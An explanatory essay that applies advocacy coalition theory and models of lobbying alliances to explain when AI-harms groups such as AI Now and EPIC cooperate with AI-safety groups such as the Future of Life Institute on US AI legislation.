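# Why AI harms groups and AI safety groups form alliances: advocacy coalition theory and the evidence

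## The two kinds of AI advocacy group and what counts as an alliance

Many of the advocacy groups that want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) are either harms-focused or safety-focused. Harms-focused groups work mainly on the damage AI does now to rights, workers, consumers and children, such as when a lender's algorithm rejects people because of their race. Safety-focused groups work mainly on the danger that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it, for example to build a biological weapon, or because people lose control of it. The two kinds quarrelled in public in 2023, and some harms-focused researchers argue that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. Yet organisations of both kinds have signed the same letters and backed the same bills. Political scientists have seen rivals sometimes cooperate like this in older fights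 over tobacco and the environment.

### Harms-focused groups

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation founded in 2017, focuses on commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and the lack of public accountability. It accepts no corporate donations. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) opposed the federal bill on the ground that it would speed up data centre construction and remove the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies.

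The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has worked on privacy since 1994 and treats AI partly as an extension of that work. It wants rules on transparency, oversight and accountability that bind government agencies as well as companies. EPIC supports the People-First Chatbot Act, a bill in Congress that would protect chatbot users from exploitative data practices and hold companies accountable for the harm their products cause.

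Civil rights organisations form a third part of this side. In a July 2026 letter to House Democrats, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) described itself as a coalition of more than 240 national groups. *The Innovation Framework* (2025), from its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, is a guide for those who invest in, build and use AI. The *AI Civil Rights Act*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law of a bill it promotes, shows most clearly what this side wants in law. The bill would ban AI-driven discrimination in areas such as housing, jobs, health care and credit. It would require developers and users of high-impact systems to get independent audits before and after deployment, and it would let individuals, states and federal regulators enforce the law.

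### Safety-focused groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, makes the most far-reaching demands of the groups described here. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a pause on experiments with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human experts at general tasks. The moratorium would end only after a worldwide process of deliberation and consent, and once developers could offer safety guarantees in proportion to the risk. FLI also asks for licences, audits and liability for developers, which a legislature could enact soon.

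The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement, signed by many AI scientists and company heads, that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that a later FLI letter against superintelligence had drawn over 50,000 signatories. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington lobbying organisation under the former congressman Brad Carson, works more on ordinary legislation.

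Encode, a youth-led group that began as Encode Justice, is harder to classify. It lobbies on catastrophic risk, but in October 2023 it and the Future of Life Institute wrote a letter to ask for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats (listed in *FLI Open Letters*).

### Why two labels are too few

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the picture of two camps is a caricature of real disagreements. They think one of the deepest is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety-focused people generally expect that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while harms-focused people generally put the chance of that in the foreseeable future near zero. This disagreement leads to quarrels over urgency, money and good faith. Values also differ, with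 safety-focused research tending to count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, and harms-focused research giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

The same authors find considerable common ground. Both sides doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals. The vocabulary makes the gap look wider than it is. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes harm to people whom a biased police system misidentifies. EPIC calls mass surveillance an "existential threat" to privacy and democracy, but it doesn't mean human extinction. The labels "harms-focused" and "safety-focused" can mislead too, because they describe an organisation's main concern, and the rest of its programme may overlap heavily with the other side's. FLI opposes government surveillance and near-monopolies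 in AI, which are close to AI Now's central targets. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, has published on the national security risks of weak AI safety frameworks, while AI Now staff describe extinction claims as unsubstantiated.

Some opponents of the AI industry belong to neither kind. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a 2026 Understanding AI report on the prospects for a broad movement, identifies at least three such groups.

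Trade unions mostly fight over AI in contract negotiations, as Hollywood's actors and writers did in their 2023 strikes. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that many in the labour movement see AI as the latest round of automation and surveillance. He also said that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, probably could not give a clear answer if asked for an AI policy. Parents and child-safety advocates worry about what chatbots say to teenagers.

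Opponents of data centres may object only to a particular building project. In Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people, over a hundred residents spoke against a data centre project in September 2025, and almost two-thirds of them raised its water use. The developer later withdrew. Some AI safety advocates consider complaints about data centres' water use greatly exaggerated, and Merchant said that Senator Bernie Sanders's remarks on existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left. So these other parties do not consistently side with either AI harms groups or AI safety groups.

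A count of alliances that classifies unions as harms-focused will include many more partnerships between the two kinds of group than one that treats labour as a separate interest with its own reasons for joining.

### Degrees of cooperation

Two organisations can take the same side on a bill without ever speaking to each other. This is parallel lobbying, which is not an alliance in the strict sense. In 2024 a safety advocate complained in Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* that the two camps had both supported the European Union's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI, but were still fighting each other when they could have joined forces against the industry.

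Co-signing a letter requires some contact between groups, since somebody has to circulate the text. In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, and three partners led a letter that urged Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the Leadership Conference and the research institute Data & Society as signatories alongside ARI and Encode.

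Joint lobbying on one bill takes more cooperation, because partners must divide the work and decide which amendments they can accept. In California, a bill's outside sponsors are groups that formally put it forward with its author and campaign for it. The three outside sponsors of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, were Encode, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. Understanding AI reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

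A standing coalition has staff and money and outlives any single bill. The Leadership Conference is one, with a centre for technology policy running since September 2023, but its members come from the civil rights movement. The largest cross-issue effort of 2025, the People's AI Action Plan, also stayed on the AI harms side. The AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched it in July. Unions, environmental groups and EPIC were members, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Center for AI Safety, ARI and Encode were not. In 2026 the two sides held separate assemblies. FLI brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly, and on 19 October AI Now co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York.

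Political scientists define an advocacy coalition more strictly than most of these, as actors who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years to turn them into policy. A group can meet one of these conditions without the other.

Evidence that groups cooperate to one degree is weak evidence that they cooperate to the next, because each degree requires them to agree on more. Parallel lobbyists need only want the same outcome. Signatories have to accept a text, which they can do in an afternoon with almost no effort or money. Joint lobbyists must agree on what to give up when a legislator offers half of what they asked for, and a group that cares most about audits of powerful models may then split from one that cares most about discrimination in hiring. A standing coalition must settle whose issue comes first and who pays. FLI, for example, signed the workers' letter after the organisers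 had submitted it to Congress, so its signature shows that it was content to be publicly associated with the unions, but not whether it helped to write the text or lobby for it.

A group's absence from a joint letter doesn't prove a split between the two kinds either. In June 2026 more than a hundred signatories sent congressional leaders Demand Progress's *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter against a bill that would have limited state AI laws. AI Now signed, and so did the Alliance for Secure AI, whose name suggests it is a safety group. FLI, ARI and Encode did not sign, but neither did the Leadership Conference or EPIC, which had fought the federal government's attempts to override state laws since December 2025. An organisation may not sign a letter because it has written its own, or because nobody asked it to.

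Groups can also cooperate and compete at once. Understanding AI notes that in a 2026 Democratic primary in North Carolina, a political fund under Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, while Sanders, who has become one of the safety movement's most prominent allies in Congress, endorsed her challenger. In February 2026, the safety group Pause AI and the left-leaning Pull the Plug organised a protest in Britain. One attendee who fears extinction from AI felt afterwards that the other side had not cooperated with him at all.

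### Venue, framing and preemption

A venue is an institution that decides an issue, such as a legislature, an agency or a court, and one law can pass through several. Colorado enacted an AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state rewrote the act before any judge had ruled, and EPIC objected that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The venue also affects which skills are useful. EPIC's litigators, who file briefs in federal courts, would help less in a contest over television advertising. Control of a venue can change too. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,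 expect that states may still move faster than Congress.

Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it defines the problem. FLI's 2024 position paper is largely about superintelligence, but its February 2026 advertising campaign focuses on lost jobs, family life and the hands that built America. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a budget of up to $8 million for the campaign. The launch featured Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. FLI still wants rules for AI, but the ads give viewers a different reason for them. AI Now frames the issue in the opposite way from FLI's 2024 paper. At an expert roundtable in October 2026, its senior director, Kate Brennan, tried to move the discussion from "abstract risk" to harms that companies are already causing.

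Preemption occurs when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed, as the US minimum wage does, or a ceiling that bars them from adding stricter rules.

The bill that the June 2026 letter opposed would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them the power to regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months. Supporters called the ban on state rules narrow. The letter's signatories answered that building and use can't be cleanly separated, because it is mostly during training that a company makes a model refuse to help with a bioweapon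 or stops an algorithm from denying loans by race. If they are right, the ban would have blocked state laws that matter to both kinds of group. The audits, however, would mainly have served the safety groups, so an offer like this could divide the two.

### The question and four explanations

The question is when groups that want AI regulated for different reasons will work together, and how closely, from parallel lobbying to a standing coalition. The research and the record of AI advocacy suggest four possible explanations.

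- **A shared opponent.** Groups cooperate when the same adversary, here the large AI companies and their allies in government, threatens what each of them wants.
- **Framing.** Groups cooperate when someone presents the issue in terms that both can use, such as the safety of children.
- **Venue.** Groups cooperate when the institution that will decide the issue gives them a reason to need each other, for example because a bill must win votes from both parties.
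- **Belief distance.** Groups cooperate when their basic views of the problem, its causes and who should act on it lie close together, and keep apart when those views do not.

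## Theory: alliances built on shared beliefs

Belief distance has the most developed theory of the four explanations. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain disputes that involve conflicting goals and difficult technical questions and may run for decades. They assumed that people who work on a policy hold strong beliefs about it, look for allies who share those beliefs, and try to turn the beliefs into law before their opponents can do the same. Researchers had used the framework in more than 80 case studies, on subjects as varied as offshore oil, domestic violence and sport, by the time Sabatier and Christopher Weible restated it in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007).

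### The policy subsystem

Sabatier and Weible argue that modern government is so complex that nobody can follow every issue, so people specialise, and most policy comes out of negotiation among specialists. A policy subsystem consists of the people who regularly try to influence one topic in one territory, such as water policy in California. It includes legislators, agency officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers, journalists and judges who repeatedly deal with the topic. The theory does not assume that officials are neutral, and many of them belong to a coalition. The constitution, the economy and election results affect the subsystem from outside.

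Researchers must decide where one subsystem ends and the next begins. Sabatier and Weible advise them to follow the institutions that structure how people deal with one another. One study treated American car pollution as a separate subsystem from air pollution in general, because cars had their own title in the Clean Air Act, their own large units in the federal and Californian agencies, and largely their own lobbyists and researchers.

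AI is hard to treat as a single policy subsystem. Civil rights officials and bank regulators deal with a lender's biased algorithm, while national security officials, who may not otherwise work with them, deal with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If harms-focused and safety-focused groups work in different subsystems, the framework gives no particular reason to expect them to ally or feud. It applies to them where they argue over the same laws, as they do when Congress considers overriding state AI rules.

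### Three layers of belief

Deep core beliefs are the most general layer. They include assumptions about human nature and views on how to rank values such as liberty and equality, whose welfare comes first, and how much to leave to markets. The political left and right differ at this level. These beliefs apply to almost every policy topic and form largely in childhood, so they hardly ever change.

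Policy core beliefs apply those general values to a single subsystem. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose interests count and who should have the authority to act. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith listed eleven components. Deep core beliefs don't fully determine policy core beliefs. Conservatives usually prefer market solutions, yet some accept much more government intervention against water pollution than they would elsewhere, because they recognise that the market fails there. Sharing deep values is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreeing on a particular policy topic.

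Some policy core beliefs are about what should happen across the whole subsystem, such as whether to allow drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Sabatier and Weible suggest that such beliefs "might be the stickiest glue that binds coalitions together" when they have divided people for a long time.

Secondary beliefs cover only part of a policy subsystem, such as the details of a rule, the budget of a programme or the seriousness of a problem in one place. Changing them takes less evidence and agreement among fewer people. Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, most participants divide over whether to develop land or preserve it, but the two sides might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

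The line between policy core and secondary beliefs is less clear in practice. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, give the example of nuclear power. As one way to cut emissions, it should be a secondary matter, but in many countries it is so controversial that it works more like a policy core belief. They therefore use their data to identify core beliefs, counting whichever ones divide the people in a subsystem. This is practical, but it means a belief can be core in one country and secondary in another, which makes predictions about core beliefs harder to refute.

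### Coordination, resources and the devil shift

Members of a coalition must share policy core beliefs and coordinate, either strongly or weakly. In strong coordination, allies draw up a common plan and carry it out. In weak coordination, each group watches what the others do and adjusts its own activity to fit. Parallel lobbying therefore counts as coordination only if the groups respond to each other's actions. According to Sabatier and Weible, most policy subsystems contain two to five coalitions.

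Coalitions also differ in the resources they can use to influence policy. Sabatier and Weible list six: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters who will turn out, money and skilful leadership. A dominant coalition usually has more members in public office than its rivals. Resources also vary among AI advocacy groups. For example, EPIC has litigators, while FLI has money for advertising.

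The framework's best-known psychological claim is the devil shift, the tendency of people in a policy fight to see their opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are. Sabatier and Weible derive it from two findings in psychology. People filter new information through their existing beliefs, so members of rival coalitions read the same report differently and come to distrust each other. People also feel losses more keenly than gains, so they remember defeats better than victories. When opponents seem malicious and strong, losing to them looks very harmful, so allies draw closer together and talk less to the other side.

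Weible and Ingold (2018), in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, write that coalitions form in response to threats and that members stay mobilised because they expect their opponents to win if they stop.

For AI harms and AI safety groups, the effect depends on whom each group sees as its opponent. A harms-focused group that sees the AI companies as the enemy will tend to exaggerate their power, which gives it more reason to join forces with a safety-focused group. If it sees the safety-focused group as helping the companies, it will exaggerate the danger that group poses too and stay away. But in the framework, a common enemy holds together people who already share a policy core, and Sabatier and Weible don't claim that it can unite people who don't.

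### Predictions about coalitions

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith wrote their claims as hypotheses that evidence could refute. Three of them concern how long coalitions last and what their members agree on:

- Where a major controversy turns on the policy core, "the lineup of allies and opponents tends to be rather stable" for about ten years.
- Members of a coalition "will show substantial consensus on issues pertaining to the policy core", but less on secondary aspects.
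- An actor or coalition will give up secondary aspects of its beliefs "before acknowledging weaknesses in the policy core".

The stability hypothesis applies only to major controversies in which the policy core is in dispute, so rivals who sign one letter about a secondary matter do not contradict it. It also covers a decade, which is longer than most AI legislation has existed. Groups that quarrelled in 2023 and lobbied together in 2026 show that alliances can change within three years, but not whether a stable pattern will follow.

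If the hypothesis about concessions holds, a civil rights group that wants audits for discrimination will compromise with its allies on how often the audits take place before it compromises on whether discrimination is the main problem.

A further hypothesis is that leaders of purposive groups, which exist to promote a cause, have less freedom in the positions they take than leaders of groups that serve their members' economic interests. A trade association can accept a deal that benefits its members financially, but the head of an advocacy group has to explain the same deal to people who joined because of their beliefs. Most of the harms-focused and safety-focused organisations are purposive, so they may find compromise harder than their overlapping demands suggest.

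In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt call the evidence on these hypotheses mixed because some studies found stable membership and others found defections.

### How policy changes

People resist changing their policy core beliefs, so Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith first argued that major policy change needed a shock from outside the subsystem. Their example was American car pollution policy, which changed after the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the election of Ronald Reagan. Such a shock can shift money and public attention, open or close policy venues, and put a minority coalition in charge.

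People can also learn from experience and new information. This usually affects only secondary beliefs and may take ten years or more.

Sabatier and Weible added two routes to policy change in 2007. One is a shock inside the subsystem, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Like an outside shock, it redistributes resources, but it also confirms what the minority coalition has been saying and makes the dominant coalition doubt itself. The other is a negotiated agreement between coalitions that have fought for years. It requires what dispute resolution researchers call a hurting stalemate, in which every side finds the present situation unacceptable. Agreement is also more likely when the parties have few other venues to appeal to and when they disagree about facts that research could partly settle. Sabatier and Weible think purely moral disputes, such as abortion, are unsuited to negotiation.

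Harms-focused and safety-focused groups disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. This is a question of fact, which should make the dispute easier to resolve. But another of the framework's hypotheses is that rival coalitions learn from each other most readily where accepted quantitative data and theory exist, and neither side accepts the other's estimate. More research on secondary questions, such as how to audit a model, looks likelier to bring them together than another debate about extinction.

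Coalitions have more reason to include others, share information with opponents and compromise when a country's political institutions require more agreement for major reforms. In Britain, a party with a parliamentary majority can usually act alone, while in the United States opponents can block a bill at many points, so its supporters often need more than a simple majority. But the United States also has many venues for making policy, and a group that loses in one can turn to another instead of compromising.

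The theory hypothesises that the core of a government programme will survive as long as the coalition that created it holds power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher level of government imposes a change. That exception corresponds closely to federal preemption, through which allies can lose a state AI law they won without losing any support in the state.

### Two AI groups on the three layers

The AI Now Institute and FLI are useful for a worked example because each has published far-reaching positions. Neither states its deep core beliefs explicitly, so the first row of the table is an inference from what each organisation asks for.

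| Layer | AI Now Institute (harms-focused) | Future of Life Institute (safety-focused) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Those who hold power should answer to the public | Humanity should decide together on changes that affect everyone |
| Policy core: the problem | Commercial surveillance, the power of a few companies and weak public accountability, all present now | Advanced AI that nobody can show to be safe |
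| Policy core: who should act | Public authorities, including local, state and tribal ones | Governments, together with a worldwide process of deliberation and consent |
| Policy core: main demand | Public control over the companies | A pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence |
| Secondary | Opposition to a federal bill that would speed up data centre construction, and to a three-year ban on state rules for building AI | Licences, audits and liability for developers |

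Suppose AI harms groups and AI safety groups differed only in their deep core beliefs, such as how much weight to give future generations. Both could still conclude that a few companies are releasing dangerous systems without public control and that governments must impose binding rules on them. They would then share a policy core and, if they also coordinated, would belong to one coalition on AI, even if they opposed each other on taxes or foreign aid. They should support each other on one bill after another for years. They would disagree over details, such as who performs the audits, but would give up their positions on those details before their shared policy core.

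The overlap between their programmes on surveillance and near-monopolies supports this reading.

The two sides may differ in policy core. AI Now staff have called extinction claims unsubstantiated, whereas FLI's moratorium makes little sense unless those claims are well founded. If so, the two sides belong to separate coalitions, each with its own long-term partners, and cooperate only where their secondary positions agree. Audits are a good candidate, since an auditor can check the same model for racial bias and for its ability to help make a weapon. The partnership would be like an agreement about steep slopes at Lake Tahoe. It would be vulnerable to offers that mainly serve one side, such as the federal bill that offered audits in exchange for a ban on state rules.

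Sabatier and Weible also describe a case between these two. In a dispute over marine protected areas in California, commercial and recreational fishers both opposed the reserves. But they disagreed about what had caused the problem and coordinated in different patterns, so their coalition had two parts. Harms-focused and safety-focused groups might likewise agree that governments must restrain AI companies but disagree about what makes AI dangerous.

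The number of coalitions a researcher finds depends partly on how many components of the policy core they measure. Sabatier and Weible say that measuring two or three components is enough to identify at least two coalitions, but they advise measuring as many as possible because splits within a coalition often appear on the other components.

AI Now and FLI differ so much in the rows on the problem and the main demand that they fit better in two coalitions than in one. This may not be true of every pair. Encode, for example, has asked for policies that address present harms and emerging threats together, so it may be closer to the harms-focused groups than FLI is.

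### Why a new subsystem may not fit

These predictions come mainly from mature subsystems, in which agencies, lobby groups and researchers have long specialised in a topic. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) identifies three marks of a nascent subsystem: an issue, or a new way of framing it, has recently reached the political agenda; governments have adopted no policy on it, or only one very new measure; and it is not yet settled which level of government is responsible.

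AI policy in the United States fits this description fairly well. Colorado has already rewritten its AI Act, and Congress and the states still disagree about who should regulate AI companies. The European Union, which has an AI Act, is further along.

The age of the organisations is less clear evidence of whether AI policy is a nascent or mature subsystem. Sabatier and Weible judged that water policy on Putah Creek, in California, was moving from nascent to mature when its lobby groups and researchers had been active for only five to eight years. AI Now and FLI are both older than that, and EPIC has worked for over thirty years on privacy, which is surely a mature subsystem. AI policy may therefore be mature on privacy and discrimination but nascent on superintelligence.

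Ingold and colleagues give two reasons why shared beliefs should predict alliances less well in a new subsystem. People have not yet worked out which specific measures follow from their general views, and they don't know each other's positions well enough to find like-minded partners. Other reasons for working together then matter more, such as a common opponent, trust, or a partner's money and contacts.

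When an existing subsystem absorbs a new issue, the old coalitions tend to carry over. When the issue creates its own subsystem, Ingold and colleagues expect fragmented beliefs and coalitions of convenience, in which partners with different goals cooperate temporarily. Civil rights and privacy groups brought existing allies into AI policy, so their side should look more settled than the safety-focused side, whose main concern had no established subsystem.

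The same researchers surveyed organisations in three new Swiss subsystems: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 organisations), food waste (47) and antimicrobial resistance (37). In each case they sorted the organisations into two clusters by policy core beliefs, then sorted them again by their preferred policy instruments. They also asked each organisation which others it strongly coordinated with.

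Grouping organisations by policy core beliefs rarely produced the same clusters as grouping them by the policy instruments they favoured. On fracking, six green and left-wing organisations differed from the rest in their policy core beliefs, while a different four differed from the rest in opposing a ban. On food waste, organisations in the smaller policy core cluster coordinated with 25% of their possible partners in the other cluster but only 17% of those in their own. Across the three cases, coordination was densest among the four opponents of a fracking ban, who had 58% of possible ties and shared a position on a policy instrument but not a distinctive policy core.

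These results weakly support the idea that beliefs guide alliances less in new subsystems. Four organisations have only twelve possible ties, so the 58% is seven ties, and one organisation's answers could change it a lot. The researchers also did not survey a mature subsystem for comparison, and they note that like-minded organisations don't always cluster in mature ones either.

If AI policy resembles the Swiss cases, a joint campaign by a harms-focused group and a safety-focused group is weak evidence that their policy core beliefs have moved closer. The campaign may be a coalition of convenience, which Satoh and colleagues expect to be short-lived. A public quarrel between such groups would also be weak evidence of a permanent division, because each side may not yet know what the other would accept.

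### Who pays for acting together

Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, raised the main theoretical objection to the framework. Shared beliefs can explain who agrees with whom, but not why those who agree should take on the work of acting together. An organisation that will benefit from a law whether or not it helps to pass it has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

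Schlager's example was a study of American offshore oil leasing from 1969 to 1986, which found environmental groups and oil companies in two stable, opposed camps. The study classified each camp as a coalition because its members expressed similar views, not because anyone had observed them working together. It attributed changes in the federal agencies' positions to the oil crises and the Carter presidency, not to the coalitions.

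Cooperation takes effort at every step. Allies have to agree on what the problem is and then on a policy, although any policy will benefit some of them more than others. To do more than that, they must divide the expense and check that everyone keeps their promises.

Drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how people manage shared resources, Schlager proposed that people with similar beliefs are more likely to start cooperating if they deal with each other repeatedly, can easily learn about each other and expect a policy that treats each of them fairly. A coalition is more likely to last if those who benefit from it are members, if what members receive is related to what they contribute, and if they monitor one another. Schlager still treated shared beliefs as a cause, arguing that they make all these problems of cooperation easier to solve.

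In 2007, Sabatier and Weible gave three reasons why people in a coalition cooperate instead of free-riding. People who share beliefs trust each other more, which makes cooperation easier. The devil shift makes them overestimate what they would lose by staying out. And weak coordination takes so little effort that they gain little by leaving it to others. Sabatier and Weible acknowledged that no empirical study had yet examined these reasons. The third also doesn't explain harder cases, such as standing coalitions with staff and a budget, which need much more than weak coordination.

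A fuller explanation is that organisations cooperate because they depend on each other's resources. Fenger and Klok (2001), in *Interdependency, beliefs, and coalition behavior*, proposed adding interdependency to the framework. Sabatier and Weible added a list of coalition resources but left the role of interdependence for future research. By 2020, resources had become part of the concept itself. *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions* (Weible, Ingold and colleagues, 2020) lists five attributes of a coalition: policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination, resources and stability.

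Self-interest has been harder to fit into advocacy coalition theory. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) propose the term "material beliefs" for the views of actors who pursue their own interests, so that researchers can study these actors alongside those with broader social goals.

Groups can ally because they need each other's resources, whether or not they share a policy core. FLI can pay for national advertising, and the Leadership Conference can speak for a large civil rights membership. Each could benefit from what the other has, even if they disagree about extinction risk.

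## Theory: alliances between groups that disagree

If groups ally because each needs something the other has, each must still decide whether the partner's help outweighs the drawbacks of the alliance. Political scientists who study lobbying have modelled this decision, and in their models, allies need not share a view of the problem.

### What a group gains and loses by joining

Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, assumes that an organisation compares its chances of success inside an alliance with its chances alone. It weighs any improvement against the damage to its separate identity among politicians and other interest groups. Hojnacki tested the model with a statistical analysis of groups' decisions and interviews with their representatives.

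Partners in an alliance can pool money, staff and contacts, and they can show lawmakers that a position has broad support. This evidence is stronger when the partners differ. A senator learns more from hearing that a civil rights organisation agrees with a group that worries about human extinction than from hearing that it agrees with another civil rights organisation.

The drawbacks of an alliance also grow with the differences between its members. Each partner loses some autonomy, because it has to accept a joint position and can't easily attack it later. Its reputation may suffer among supporters who distrust the ally. For instance, some of AI Now's supporters would presumably object if it campaigned beside a group they thought was helping AI companies. Allies may also lose funding, because a foundation that can't tell two groups apart has little reason to fund both.

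Put as a formula, a group joins when

(P together − P alone) × V > C

where P is the probability of getting the result it wants, V is what that result is worth to the group, and C is the total cost of joining. As an illustration, take a law worth 100 points to a group that has a 20% chance of getting it alone and a 35% chance in an alliance. The alliance is worth 15 points, so the group joins if the costs come to 10 points and stays out if they come to 20. Nobody can measure these quantities so exactly, but the direction in which each one pushes is clear.

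Hojnacki found that a group was likely to lose more than it gained from joining an alliance when it had only a narrow interest in the issue, or when its potential allies seemed to have little to contribute. The benefits looked substantial when the alliance included an organisation that others considered pivotal to success, when the group faced strong organised opposition, and when it represented expressive interests, meaning that its supporters want to advance a cause rather than their own incomes. Most harms-focused and safety-focused groups represent expressive interests, so they should join alliances fairly readily, even if their leaders then find it hard to accept the deal their allies negotiate.

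Later research broadly supports Hojnacki. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviews 16 articles that tested 77 hypotheses about why groups form or join lobbying coalitions. The evidence supported 57 of them. It supported 11 of 12 hypotheses that weaker groups join more often, but also 5 of 7 that stronger groups do. Perhaps a group needs some minimum strength before anyone wants it as a partner. The evidence also supported six of seven hypotheses about the issue, such as how much attention and conflict it attracts, and all three about third parties who act as brokers. Support was weaker for the idea that similar groups ally, with 7 of 11 hypotheses supported.

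These counts suggest that similarity predicts alliances less reliably than weakness or the presence of a broker does. But they don't show how large any effect was, and journals may be less willing to publish hypotheses that fail. Studies disagree on whether coalitions win more often.

Members of an alliance can still free-ride. Hojnacki argued in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* (1998) that a group may contribute to earn a reputation that will attract future partners. This works only if its allies can easily see what it does. They can see who testified at a hearing, for example, but not who telephoned a senator's staff.

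### Why a common opponent and a defensive aim make alliances cheap

A strong opponent reduces each group's chance of winning alone, so an alliance can help more, but only if the opponent is still beatable. If two groups would each have a 1% chance alone and a 2% chance together, the alliance adds almost nothing, and even a small drawback will keep them apart. A shared opponent may also reduce the drawbacks of an alliance, because supporters who dislike the partner may dislike the opponent more.

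The formula also explains how an opponent can break up an alliance. If the opponent offers one partner most of what it wants, that partner becomes more likely to succeed alone and no longer has a reason to stay. The federal offer of audits in exchange for a ban on state rules could have worked this way.

Groups that disagree can ally more easily to block a bill than to pass a reform, because they need to agree only that the bill should fail. They don't have to draft a joint alternative or decide whose issue comes first, and each can give its own reasons in its own letter. The cooperation can end with the vote, so donors have little time to confuse one group with another. Each group also knows which existing law it would lose, so the stakes are clear.

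An alliance against a bill is poor evidence that its members could write one together, because writing one would require them to agree on which AI systems to cover and which tests come first.

### Moving an issue to a friendlier venue

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced many sudden changes in policy to changes of venue, meaning the institutions that handle an issue. An issue that people regard as technical tends to stay with one agency or committee and the specialists around it. When someone persuades the public to see it differently, other institutions have a reason to take it up, and people the specialists had kept out get a hearing. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991) calls it "subsystem collapse" when interests that don't generally support an industry enter the process in critical ways, which can dramatically reverse policy.

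Groups can also seek out a friendlier institution themselves. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, defines venue shopping as the search for the decision setting where a group has the best prospects of reaching its policy goals. Pralle studied how Canadian forest campaigners took their cause abroad, and concluded that venue shopping can be more experimental and less calculated than most people assume. Groups also choose venues for reasons other than the policy result. EPIC, for example, may go to court partly because it is good at litigation.

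The application to alliances is an inference from their work. For example, a harms-focused group might promote a state bill on biased hiring software while a safety-focused group promotes one on catastrophic risk. Neither group needs the other's bill to pass, and they may compete for legislators' time. If Congress then proposes to bar states from regulating AI, both could lose the institution in which they were making progress. They can defend it together without discussing either bill, because they need to agree only that states should keep their power.

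Such an alliance depends on both groups continuing to prefer the same venue. Environmental groups have often preferred Congress to the states, according to the economist Bruce Yandle, because lobbying for one federal law is easier than working in 50 state capitals. Harms-focused or safety-focused groups might also come to prefer Congress if it became friendlier to them. A bill that barred only state rules on how companies build AI could also divide the groups, because one that works mainly on how employers and lenders use AI might accept it.

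### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

Groups that want to pass a measure, not just block one, need a way to set aside their deeper disagreements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one method an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule or decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters could not have agreed on why people have rights.

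Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed this method for AI policy two years before the harms-focused and safety-focused camps quarrelled in public. Their "near-term" and "long-term" camps correspond roughly to these two groups. They say the method suits cases where the theoretical disagreement looks intractable and both sides share practical problems that need urgent attention. A disagreement can be intractable because nobody will settle it soon, or because people lack the time to argue it through. The disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI fits the first description quite well.

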